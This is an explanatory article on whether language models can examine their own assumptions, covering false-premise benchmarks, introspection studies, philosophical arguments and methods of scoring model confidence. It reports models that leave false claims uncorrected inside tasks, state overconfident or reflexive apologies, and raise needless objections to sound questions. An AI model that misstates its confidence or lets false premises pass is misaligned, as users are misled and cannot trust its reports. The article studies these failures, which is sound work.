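# Can AI systems examine their own assumptions? Evidence on self-knowledge and calibration

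## What does it mean for an AI system to examine its own assumptions?

An assumption is a proposition that an answer relies on without giving support for it. People who give advice make assumptions all the time, and a good adviser examines them by noticing each one, asking what supports it, telling the client, and changing the advice if the support is poor. Some writers claim that AI systems cannot do this with their own assumptions, and they mostly mean large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on which assumptions are meant and what counts as examining them.

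### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

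p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge opened in" and, treating each year as one token, the model at T = 1 gives 60% to 1931, 30% to 1954 and 10% to 1962. At T = 0.5 the same scores yield about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. These are probabilities of what comes next in a text. A 60% chance of writing "1931" is not yet a 60% chance that the bridge opened in 1931, and how closely such numbers track the truth is the subject of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy.

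Training produces the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections when the network makes mistakes. The resulting base model can continue almost any text and has absorbed facts, errors and habits of speech from those examples. In post-training, developers refine the base model, partly by training it on selected datasets and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer, while a newer variant rewards answers that a developer can verify, as in mathematics or programming.

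Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The same report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such steps answers "a sugar cube" and then reinterprets each line to fit. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, finds that two of them fit badly, and settles on the coffee bean. A chain of thought thus lets the model state an assumption before the answer depends on it, though it isn't guaranteed to include the important ones.

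As it processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations or hidden states. When people ask whether a model can observe its "internal states", they mean these numbers.

### Four kinds of assumption

Take an invented case. The town of Aldern has two bridges, one for cars and one for trains, and engineers repaired both in 2019. A user asks a chatbot why the 2019 repair of the Aldern bridge failed. The chatbot replies that the repair of the road bridge failed because the engineers underestimated corrosion in steelwork from 1931, and it cites two newspaper stories about a lane closure the following winter. In fact both repairs held, the user meant the railway bridge, and the road bridge opened in 1954. The answer contains four kinds of assumption:

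- A supplied assumption, or premise, is one that the user's question or documents state or presuppose. Here it is that the repair failed, which the word "why" takes for granted.
- An added assumption is one that the model introduces to fill a gap in the task. The question left open which bridge the user meant, and the model picked one.
- A learned assumption is a belief or tendency that the model acquired in training, such as the wrong construction date.
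- A framework assumption is a concept, value or standard of evidence by which the model judges other claims. In this case, the model treats newspaper stories as enough to establish why a structure failed.

The kinds on this list can overlap. Three are defined by where the assumption came from, but a framework assumption is defined by what it does, and a model may well have learned it in training. The same proposition can also be a different kind of assumption in a different context. If the user had written "the 1931 bridge", the date would have been a supplied assumption.

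It is still useful to distinguish these kinds of assumption because each is exposed differently. To catch the false premise, the model needs a fact about the repair, from memory or a search. To catch the guess about the bridge, it needs to recognize that the question has two readings, and the information that Aldern has two bridges helps. The wrong date is harder to catch because a model that checks 1931 only against its own memory is relying on the same training that produced the error, and may produce 1931 again. No single fact can refute the reliance on newspapers, because that reliance determines which facts count as evidence against anything. An inspection report would settle the matter only for a reader who already ranks inspection reports above newspapers.

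### Four steps of examination

Examining an assumption involves noticing it, judging its support, reporting it and revising the answer, and a model can fail at any of these while managing the others. The Aldern chatbot might notice that the question presupposes a failure, look for support, find the lane closure and wrongly conclude that the premise is sound because of the framework assumption about newspapers. It might write "assuming you mean the road bridge", which reports the assumption but leaves the user to correct it. Or it might revise its answer to be about the railway bridge without telling the user that it had assumed otherwise.

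Measurements can fail to separate these steps. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test for models that take images as well as text, counts a response as detecting a false premise if it either objects to the premise or clearly proceeds from the correct one. That rule is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the user was misled, but it does not distinguish an open correction from a silent one.

Some direct evidence suggests that noticing a problem with a question and recovering the right answer are partly separate abilities, so a score for one is not a reliable measure of the other. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about fresh BBC stories, altering factual details in some questions to create false premises. Models that had scored 88–96% on well-formed questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered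 ones. The chatbot that was best at spotting false premises caught 80% of them but came second in accuracy on the altered questions. The most accurate chatbot caught only 59% but was better at finding the right source.

### When asked, unprompted, and reliably

Asking the Aldern chatbot whether the 2019 repair failed invites it to examine that premise. Asking "Why did the repair fail?" does not, and the request "Write the council a one-page summary of why the repair failed" discourages it from doing so.

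Models can be much worse at correcting false claims inside a task than when they see the claims alone. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine writing or office task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when it saw them alone and 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%, and the most robust model, Qwen3.5-Plus, from 98.7% to 79.7%. Two features of the design probably make the drop larger than it would be in ordinary use. The task text discouraged unsolicited comments, so a model that didn't correct a claim was partly following instructions. The experimenters also tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, which gave the models several chances to fail. Even so, a model's performance on false claims shown alone is a poor guide to its performance when the claims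 are part of a task.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) makes a similar point about Minerva-7B, a small model. The model can produce a correction, but this protects the user only if someone asks for one.

Questioning a premise sometimes is also different from doing so reliably. One genuine case refutes the claim that AI systems *cannot* question a premise. But someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with bridge reports needs to know both how often it catches false premises and how often it objects to sound ones, because a model that objected to every question would catch every false premise and be useless. *FPCO-Dialog* therefore also counts needless objections to correct questions. Even a fairly low rate of needless objections can make most objections mistaken. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false premise, and a model catches 90% of those but also objects to 10%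 of the sound questions. It will raise 45 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones, so about two-thirds of its objections will be mistaken.

### Self-knowledge, metacognition and introspection

Nothing so far requires the model to look inward. Whether the Aldern repair failed is a fact about a bridge, and the model can check it like any other fact. Looking inward starts to matter when the question is about the model itself, such as whether it recalled the date or guessed it, or whether it tends to trust newspapers too much. Writers use three terms here and often confuse them.

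Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell what it knows, can do or tends to do. This knowledge can come from any source. For example, a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design of current language models, because developers trained it to say so. Training could also teach it that the dates it gives for minor bridges are often wrong.

Metacognition is monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) focuses on monitoring and evaluation, with judgments of confidence as the central case. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), treats monitoring and control as parts of a loop, but notes that researchers on language models have not agreed on a definition of metacognition. Noticing and judging an assumption would fall under monitoring,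 and revising the answer under control. The survey's findings suggest that monitoring often fails to guide control, since even when a model has usable information about how hard a task is, that information often does not change what the model does.

Introspection is the narrower ability to report an internal state by means that depend on that state, rather than by inference from outward evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The causal path must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey explains this last condition with a thought experiment in which someone stimulates a model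 so that it is inclined to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" was the most likely word to finish the sentence. Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this condition.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They asked a Gemini model running at low temperature whether its temperature was high or low. The model inferred from the consistency of its recent answers that it was fairly low, and they accept this as a minimal case of introspection. Lindsey's third condition excludes it, since anyone reading the same answers could have drawn the same conclusion. The inference did not require privileged access, meaning access to one's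 own states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a network computes is computed from its hidden states. A model that classifies film reviews as favourable or hostile also uses its hidden states, and nobody says that it introspects. Singh and colleagues require a second-order process, one that represents the first-order state as such, and find the present evidence insufficient. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable verdict about leading models, but it defines introspection as reasoning about one's own policy, roughly one's dispositions to respond. Lindsey would call much of that self-modelling rather than introspection. Part of the disagreement over whether models introspect is therefore about what the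 word means, and a positive or negative finding means little without the definition behind it.

A model can produce the sentence "I may be wrong" without having any of these abilities. Human writing is full of people reflecting on their own minds, and Lindsey writes that this gives models "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents". Comșa and Shanahan asked another Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing.

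*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained only on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. The model used formulas of ignorance, such as "this foolish minister does not know", at a rate of 8.3% on familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, ministers say this before giving long, confident answers, and the model had learned this convention. Yet it assigned markedly lower probability to invented historical events than to real ones, so it had some internal signal of unfamiliarity that its wording did not express. The comparison of formulas rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen, Lian and colleagues call it suggestive. It also cannot settle how informative hedges are in modern chatbots, because post-training has shaped how those systems hedge. Liu and colleagues report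 that the uncertainty such chatbots state largely fails to match their internal uncertainty, though some prompts and training methods improve the match.

A hedge helps readers spot errors only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If a chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the phrase doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. If the Classical Chinese model made more errors on unfamiliar questions, its hedges would have appeared more often with right answers than with wrong ones. A hedge that tracks errors is evidence of self-knowledge. To count as metacognition in the fuller sense, it should also affect what the model does next, for instance by leading it to look up the date of the bridge. To test for introspection, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state and see whether its words change too.

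## Why do some argue that AI systems cannot question their own premises?

The claim that AI systems cannot question their own premises can mean at least three things. It may mean that they cannot do it at all, so whatever looks like questioning is something else. It may mean that they cannot do it reliably, because they miss many bad premises or object to good ones. Or it may mean only that they cannot question all their premises at once, which is a matter of logic and applies to people too. A single genuine case of questioning would refute only the first meaning. Writers who defend the claim rarely say which meaning they intend, and some arguments that sound like proofs of the first support something weaker.

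### No internal monitor

The bluntest denial comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, who write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". People, on their account, monitor their own uncertainty, and this leads them to double-check facts, revise faulty assumptions or withhold judgment. Applied to premises, the argument is:

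1. To question a premise, a system needs some internal signal that the premise may be wrong.
2. A language model computes only which continuations of a text are likely, and nothing in it separates true continuations from false ones.
3. So a language model cannot question a premise, and when it writes "I'm not sure", the phrase is only wording.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues support the second step by describing text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which the points are tokens and the links carry learned probabilities. Settings such as temperature change how the walk explores the graph but do not steer it towards truth. They argue that larger models only estimate the probabilities better. On this view, the walk produces hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact, in the same way that it produces true statements.

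This argument does not distinguish what a model outputs from what it computes along the way. Training rewards good prediction, so a network may learn to compute anything that improves prediction, including how familiar a subject is, as the small model trained on Classical Chinese seems to have done. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also contrast people, who can refrain from judging, with models, which must always predict. A model must produce a token, but the tokens can spell out "I don't know", and a chatbot that writes this about the Aldern bridge has not judged it.

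Whether such a sentence reflects an internal signal is an empirical question. If models have no signal at all, several things should follow:

- A model's confidence should be no higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, once experimenters allow for how hard each question looks to an outsider.
- Hedges should be no more common with wrong answers than with right ones.
- When a model may abstain, the questions it skips should be no harder for it than the questions it answers.
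- A statistical classifier that reads the model's activations should be no better at picking out the model's errors than one that reads only surface features, such as the topic and the length of the answer.

If these predictions fail, models have some usable information about their own errors. They might still lack privileged access, which experiments on introspection address separately.

Tests of confidence can only partly address the claim Quattrociocchi and colleagues make. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, and they write that it persists "even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". On their view, a model could pass every test of confidence and still evaluate nothing. They can fairly reply that the process matters as well as the output, and they do call for tests of the process. But those tests would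 require someone to specify what a network must compute to count as evaluating. Without that specification, evidence can settle whether models have a signal of error, but not whether they "really" judge.

A popular version of the argument rests on everyday experience. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes chatbots that readily admit a mistake when a user points it out and then often make another, which suggests that the apology may be a reflex. The anecdote does not include how chatbots respond to users who wrongly accuse them of an error, which is needed to test this. If a chatbot apologises 95% of the time in both cases, the apology is no evidence that its answer was wrong. If it apologises to 95% of the users who are right and 40% of those who are wrong, it has some ability to judge its own answer, though not one that a user should rely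 on heavily.

Researchers can find chatbots overconfident without thinking the fault is permanent. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes a researcher behind one such study, who suggests that a chatbot might judge its own abilities better after thousands or millions of trials.

### Bound to the data

Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that language models are tied to what people have already written. They say new knowledge often begins with a belief that the available evidence fails to support or even contradicts, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. A model's outputs, by contrast, follow the frequencies of claims and word patterns in its training text. If both premises hold, a model cannot reject a learned assumption that nearly all of its training text shares, which is a serious limit when a whole field is mistaken.

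In their main thought experiment, Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published by then. Its training text would contain many centuries of astronomy in the tradition of Aristotle and Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, and very little by Copernicus. Felin and Holweg conclude that, if asked about Galileo's view that the earth moves around the sun, the model would call it delusional. They add that it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose astrological writings were popular among the educated. The model could not tell a belief that is ahead of its time from one that is false.

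Felin and Holweg develop the argument with the case of powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and inferred that people could not fly either. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. In 1903, shortly before the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* estimated that flight was between one million and ten million years away. Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg argue that this belief led the brothers to look for evidence that nobody yet had. They divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, studied how birds position their wings in a turn, and built a wind tunnel. Their measurements showed that some of the German aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal's lift figures were too high.

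Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, replies that a model's stance depends on its instructions as well as its data. Claude 3 Sonnet answered no when asked plainly whether an ordinary table is conscious, but when first told that it was a creative scientist who develops theories for unexpected phenomena, it responded that nobody can rule out some rudimentary awareness in a table. Hunter grants that a model that cannot act on its environment cannot create new knowledge about it. But he argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a system could carry one out if it learned to predict the next suitable action as it now predicts the next word.

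Hunter's example shows that a model can produce a contrarian view on request, but that isn't enough to support the argument. The user told the model to be contrarian, and the same instruction would make a model doubt the sun-centred system as readily as the earth-centred one. The important ability is picking the right consensus to doubt. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that people find this hard too, and admit that they chose the case of flight opportunistically. Presumably, many other people held beliefs as firmly as Wilbur Wright did, and those beliefs came to nothing.

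The flight case may offer a better reply. LeConte argued from the weight of birds that human flight was impossible. A careful reader can see the gap in this inference without any new data, because an engine is not a bird's muscle. Reading an argument closely can be enough to find that a premise lacks support, while finding out what is true may take experiments, such as wind tunnel tests. Felin and Holweg's case is mostly about finding out what is true. A model in 1888 might have been able to identify the gap in LeConte's argument even if it could not have established that people can fly.

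The premise about frequencies is also too simple for current models. Post-training changes which claims a model endorses without changing how often those claims occur in the original text. Part of the argument is also out of date, a possibility the paper allows for by limiting its argument to past and current AI. The paper says that AI models cannot solve new problems, and it cites François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles, as a test of whether a system can solve problems that its training data did not contain. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, verified a score of 97.5% for that model on the first version of the puzzles. Rejecting the accepted astronomy of one's century would still take much more than solving an unfamiliar puzzle.

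### No conjecture, no criticism

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) adopts the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism. A thinker guesses at an explanation, looks for faults in it and guesses again. Deutsch argues that adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in is not enough, because it can only choose among or fine-tune guesses that someone has already made. Goals and standards are also ideas, so a thinker can criticise them too. Existing programs, however, work towards goals that their designers fixed in advance, which would mean that they cannot question the premises built into those goals.

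His example is the chess engine. He writes that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the program's search ever more narrowly to lines of play likely to win. A person can decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a different game, but the engine's designers have removed any capacity to consider this.

Deutsch's argument is about the design of existing programs, so it depends on whether he describes them accurately. He does not claim that machines could never do better. In an interview, TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he said that "at the moment" no computer program can speculate and criticise. His 2019 essay describes all thinking as a form of computation. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable but very hard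 to build, and as the opposite of present AI.

That description fits chess engines better than language models. Developers do fix a language model's training objective, but that doesn't determine what the trained system will be able to do. In Deutsch's own account of human origins, for example, the brain evolved because it helped people preserve their culture, not because it helped them innovate, and for hundreds of thousands of years they hardly innovated. Yet to copy one another's behaviour they had to guess what others were trying to achieve and correct their guesses, and the same abilities later produced science. If selection for faithful copying could produce critics, we can't rule out in advance that training for prediction might too, though this doesn't show that it has.

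He also sets a higher standard than questioning most premises requires. A chatbot does not need to choose its own goals to notice that the Aldern repair held, just as an auditor can find real faults in accounts while following a client's instructions. Goals matter when the premise is part of the goal, for example if the chatbot should ask whether the council needs a report on the repair at all.

Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for thinking the way engineers test software, and he calls a test for disobedience paradoxical. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.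 A program that could not do this might still question ordinary premises well.

### No reflective justification

Philosophers disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge. Internalists say the believer must have access to good reasons for it. Reliabilists say the belief only has to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that both standards matter for a society's knowledge, but that only the internalist one establishes truth in a field and allows knowledge to grow.

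In one of Hila's examples, someone may accept that there are infinite numbers of different sizes because mathematicians are reliable, or may work through the proof and see why this follows from the axioms. Hila says the person has "reflective knowledge" only in the second case. Hila then argues that evaluating a claim requires access to the reasons that support it, which language models lack. On this view, they also lack access to ground truth, because people select their data and the models cannot weigh evidence. They therefore pass on, more or less reliably, what people have already justified, and they will reproduce a poorly reasoned claim in their data without reflection.

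Much of this depends on what "access to reasons" means. The reasons for a proposition are usually public, such as a proof, an inspection report or a set of measurements, whereas the causes of a belief lie in the believer's history, and people often cannot recall where they learned something. To examine the claim that the Aldern repair failed, a chatbot needs the inspection report and the ability to see what follows from it, but not a record of its own training. Hila also requires that a network represent to itself the conditions through which it learns. That would help with a learned assumption such as the wrong construction date, but a chatbot does not need it to examine a premise that the user has supplied.

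Hila also concedes that people have limited time and information, so they must take the vast majority of what they know on trust. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering standards, and engineers apply equations that they have not derived. Hila asks people to examine reasons within their own area of competence and judge the reliability of their sources elsewhere. By that standard, a model that often trusts its training text is doing what people do, and the relevant question is whether it can evaluate reasons when the task calls for it. Hila's statement that models cannot weigh evidence is a factual claim, and the persistence of hallucinations, which Hila cites in support, is rather weak evidence for it. Hallucinations show that models often fail to check what they write, but people who make careless statements can still be capable of weighing evidence.

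### Gödel and the limits of formal systems

Other arguments appeal to mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about such systems. The second, that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, appears to bear directly on self-examination.

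The proof builds on the first theorem. Call the system F. Gödel found a way to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, and he used it to construct a sentence G that is equivalent, within F, to "F does not prove G". Suppose F did prove G. F can verify its own proofs, so it would also prove that it proves G, which contradicts G. Hence if F is consistent, it does not prove G. F contains enough arithmetic to carry out this same reasoning, so F proves the statement

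Con(F) → G

where Con(F) expresses that F is consistent. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, and a consistent F cannot do that.

Gödel's result about consistent formal systems does not show that AI systems cannot question their own premises. Some argue that it does, because an AI system is a program and a program is a kind of formal system. But a language model does not derive its answers from axioms, and it contradicts itself from one conversation to the next, so a theory made up of all its assertions would almost certainly be inconsistent. Examining an assumption is also a much smaller job than proving that all one's beliefs are consistent. Evidence that falls short of proof can be enough to show, for example, that a road bridge did not open in 1931. And a system's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent system proves every statement,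 including the statement that it is consistent.

The best-known attempts to draw conclusions about machines from Gödel's work are those of John Lucas and Roger Penrose. As Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, summarise them, people can see that Gödel's sentences are true, so they have mathematical insights that no machine can have. The main objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves prove something narrower, using three strict definitions:

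- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but whatever it asserts must be true.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always finishes its work and answers questions about whether computer programs eventually stop. The proof uses a program that first queries A about whether the program itself will stop. If A answers "yes", the program runs forever. If A gives any other response, including "don't know", the program stops at once. An accurate A cannot answer "yes", because that answer would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove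 this in a few lines, but A can never give the correct answer. Retraining A to handle this program doesn't help for long, because a new program can be built around the retrained system's answers. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the result to systems that use randomness and to planning problems.

The same problem arises for people. Suppose Anna never gives a false answer, and someone asks her whether it is true that she will never answer "yes" to this question. If she answered "yes", she would be wrong, so she doesn't, and everyone who trusts her can see that the correct answer is "yes". Nothing is wrong with her reasoning. Other people can give the correct answer because it depends on her reply, not theirs. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people generally reason better than machines. They stress that their theorem is about worst cases, and that an accurate and trusted system could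 still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The theorem places almost no limit on questioning premises like those in the Aldern case, because whether the repair failed does not depend on what the chatbot answers. It also does not apply to language models, which make false claims and so are not accurate in the required sense. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for calibrated systems, which seem closer to real ones. It requires that if a system answers "halts" with probability p for some program, the program's true chance of halting lies within 0.25 of p. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. This condition is much stricter than calibration in the usual sense because it applies to each program separately. A model that gave a 50% chance of halting to each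 of a hundred programs, fifty of which halt, would be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. But if the programs involved no randomness, each true chance would be 0 or 1, and every estimate would be off by 0.5.

### The regress of assumptions

Some people argue that an AI system cannot really question its premises, because any reasoner has to rely on further premises to do so. For example, a user who doubts that a repair failed can consult an inspection report, but then relies on the report. The user can check the report against the council's archive, but then relies on the archive, and so on, so every examination leaves something unexamined.

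Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses the human version of this difficulty in questioning one's own premises in *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last years of his life. He writes that our questions and doubts depend on leaving some propositions undoubted, like the hinges on which a door turns. For example, someone looking up a date in a town's archive could not carry out the check while also doubting that the town existed last year, or that the written words still mean what they did yesterday.

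The propositions that Wittgenstein compares to hinges can still come into question later. He uses the hinge image in only a few remarks, and elsewhere in the book he compares our picture of the world to a river, in which the water moves over the bed but the bed can also shift, with no sharp line between them. On that comparison, a proposition escapes doubt because of the part it plays in an inquiry, and it can lose that part. Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, had a similar image for science. He compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, never in dry dock. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others while they do it.

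The step from "not all at once" to "not this one" is a fallacy about the order of "every" and "some". Let U(e, a) mean that examination e leaves assumption a unexamined. The regress supports

∀e ∃a U(e, a)

which means that every examination leaves some assumption unexamined. It does not support

∃a ∀e U(e, a)

which means that some particular assumption escapes every examination. In the same way, every photograph that Anna takes leaves out part of the world, but no part of the world is missing from all possible photographs for that reason. Even the stronger statement would exempt only one assumption, and the claim that AI systems cannot question any premise goes further still.

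Relying on settled premises is not a defect in itself, either. The writer Erik Larson, by contrast, complains that language models reopen premises that should stay settled.

The regress does point to a difficulty that may be worse for models than for people. Neurath's sailors need some sound planks to stand on, but a model without outside sources can test one product of its training only against others. People face this difficulty too, but they can ask someone with a different education or take a measurement. A search tool or a set of documents helps a model, unless a framework assumption, such as the Aldern chatbot's trust in newspapers, governs how the model interprets what it reads.

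### Which of these arguments can evidence test?

The table lists the claim that each argument would support if its premises held, and the findings that would count against it.

| Argument | Claim it would support | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No internal monitor (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Cannot at all | Confidence, hedges or activations that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones |
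| Bound to the data (Felin and Holweg) | Cannot at all, where the training text shares the assumption | A model trained only on old texts that rejects the errors of its period more often than the truths |
| No criticism (Deutsch) | Cannot at all, for premises built into a program's goals | A program that chooses a deep problem, solves it and explains both the choice and the solution |
| No reflective justification (Hila) | Cannot at all | Conclusions that change when experimenters refute the reasons for them, and stay put when they refute something irrelevant |
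| Formal limits (Panigrahy and Sharan) | Cannot in every case, for accurate and trusted systems | None, since it is a proof; observation can show only whether a system meets the definitions |
| Regress | Cannot all at once | None, since it is a point of logic |

The test of Felin and Holweg's argument would be hard to run cleanly. Experimenters would have to keep all later text out of the training data and still find enough old text to train a capable model. They would also have to count the true claims that the model rejects, because a model that rejected every accepted claim would agree with Galileo by default.

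The arguments about monitoring and justification each include a claim that evidence cannot test. Even if a model's confidence tracked its errors and its conclusions followed the reasons it gave, a critic could still maintain that it only imitates evaluation. The critic may be right, but that claim predicts nothing about how the model behaves, and the person who asked about the bridge would get the same corrections either way.

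Where the arguments do make predictions, most of the likely results would show models succeeding some of the time. If a model's confidence only weakly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, that is enough to refute the claim that models "lack metacognition entirely", but the confidence is still far too unreliable to depend on. Much of the dispute over whether models can question their assumptions at all then becomes one about how reliably they can, and the rate may differ from one kind of assumption to another.

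## How is a model's confidence obtained and scored?

To test whether a model has any signal of when it is wrong, researchers need a number for its confidence in each answer. They have to construct this number because a language model outputs probabilities for tokens, not for whole claims. They can calculate it from the token probabilities, ask the model to judge or rate its own answer, compare several answers to the same question, or train a classifier on the model's activations. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

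### Token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. If "(B)" gets 70%, the model's confidence in that option is 70%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this on models built at Anthropic, and the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A multiple-choice question normally lists the correct answer, and the models did best when they could assume this.

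Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer gets 59% and a twenty-token answer gets 12%, although the longer one may only be wordier. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 90% in both cases. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction has little theoretical justification, despite some practical success. Probability is also divided among different wordings of the same claim. A model can strongly favour 1931 as the year a bridge opened and still give a low probability to each wording, such as "1931" or "It opened in 1931".

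Post-training can also distort a model's confidence, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this on three sets of questions by raising the temperature to 2.5 when they converted scores into probabilities. For a choice between two options, that turns 99% into about 86%, and 90% into about 71%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had already recommended this method, called temperature scaling, as the simplest for neural networks and often the most effective. In a two-way choice, it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination, the degree to which correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

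*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tests each fact with five differently worded statements. Its confidence score is the average probability of the chosen answer across the five, counting zero wherever the model prefers another answer. Suppose four wordings favour 1931, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fifth favours 1954. The confidence in 1931 is then 3.2/5 = 0.64, whereas the first wording alone would have given 0.9. The models compared were all fairly small, and the researchers could read their probabilities directly. Companies that sell access to the leading models often withhold these probabilities.

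### Asking the model to judge its answer

Kadavath and colleagues also had models assess their own answers. They asked a question, sampled an answer, and then showed the model both, with two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is called P(True). Because the model is judging one fixed answer, the probability is no longer split among paraphrases of it.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Models also found their own answers harder to judge than answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. Performance improved when the prompt included twenty worked examples, or when the model saw five of its sampled answers before it judged one. Seeing these samples helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

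P(True) is a judgment about the world, so a good score on it does not by itself show introspection. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it or someone else wrote a piece of text.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tries to measure whether a model knows an answer before it gives one, which the paper calls P(IK), for "I know". The model has an extra output trained on trivia questions, with thirty sampled answers for each question. If twenty were correct, the training data contained twenty copies of the question labeled "I know" and ten labeled "I don't know". Given only a question, the trained model returns a probability that it will answer correctly.

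P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it was low for nearly every question, whether or not the model could answer it. It did rise, as it should, when the prompt contained a source that answered the question.

It is not entirely clear what P(IK) measures. The model might be learning which questions are hard for anyone, rather than which ones it can answer itself. Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models with different training data and found that each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. A model can also answer correctly without knowing the answer. If it is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three times in four, so an accurate P(IK) would be about 75% even if the model didn't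 know what "composite" means.

### Stated percentages

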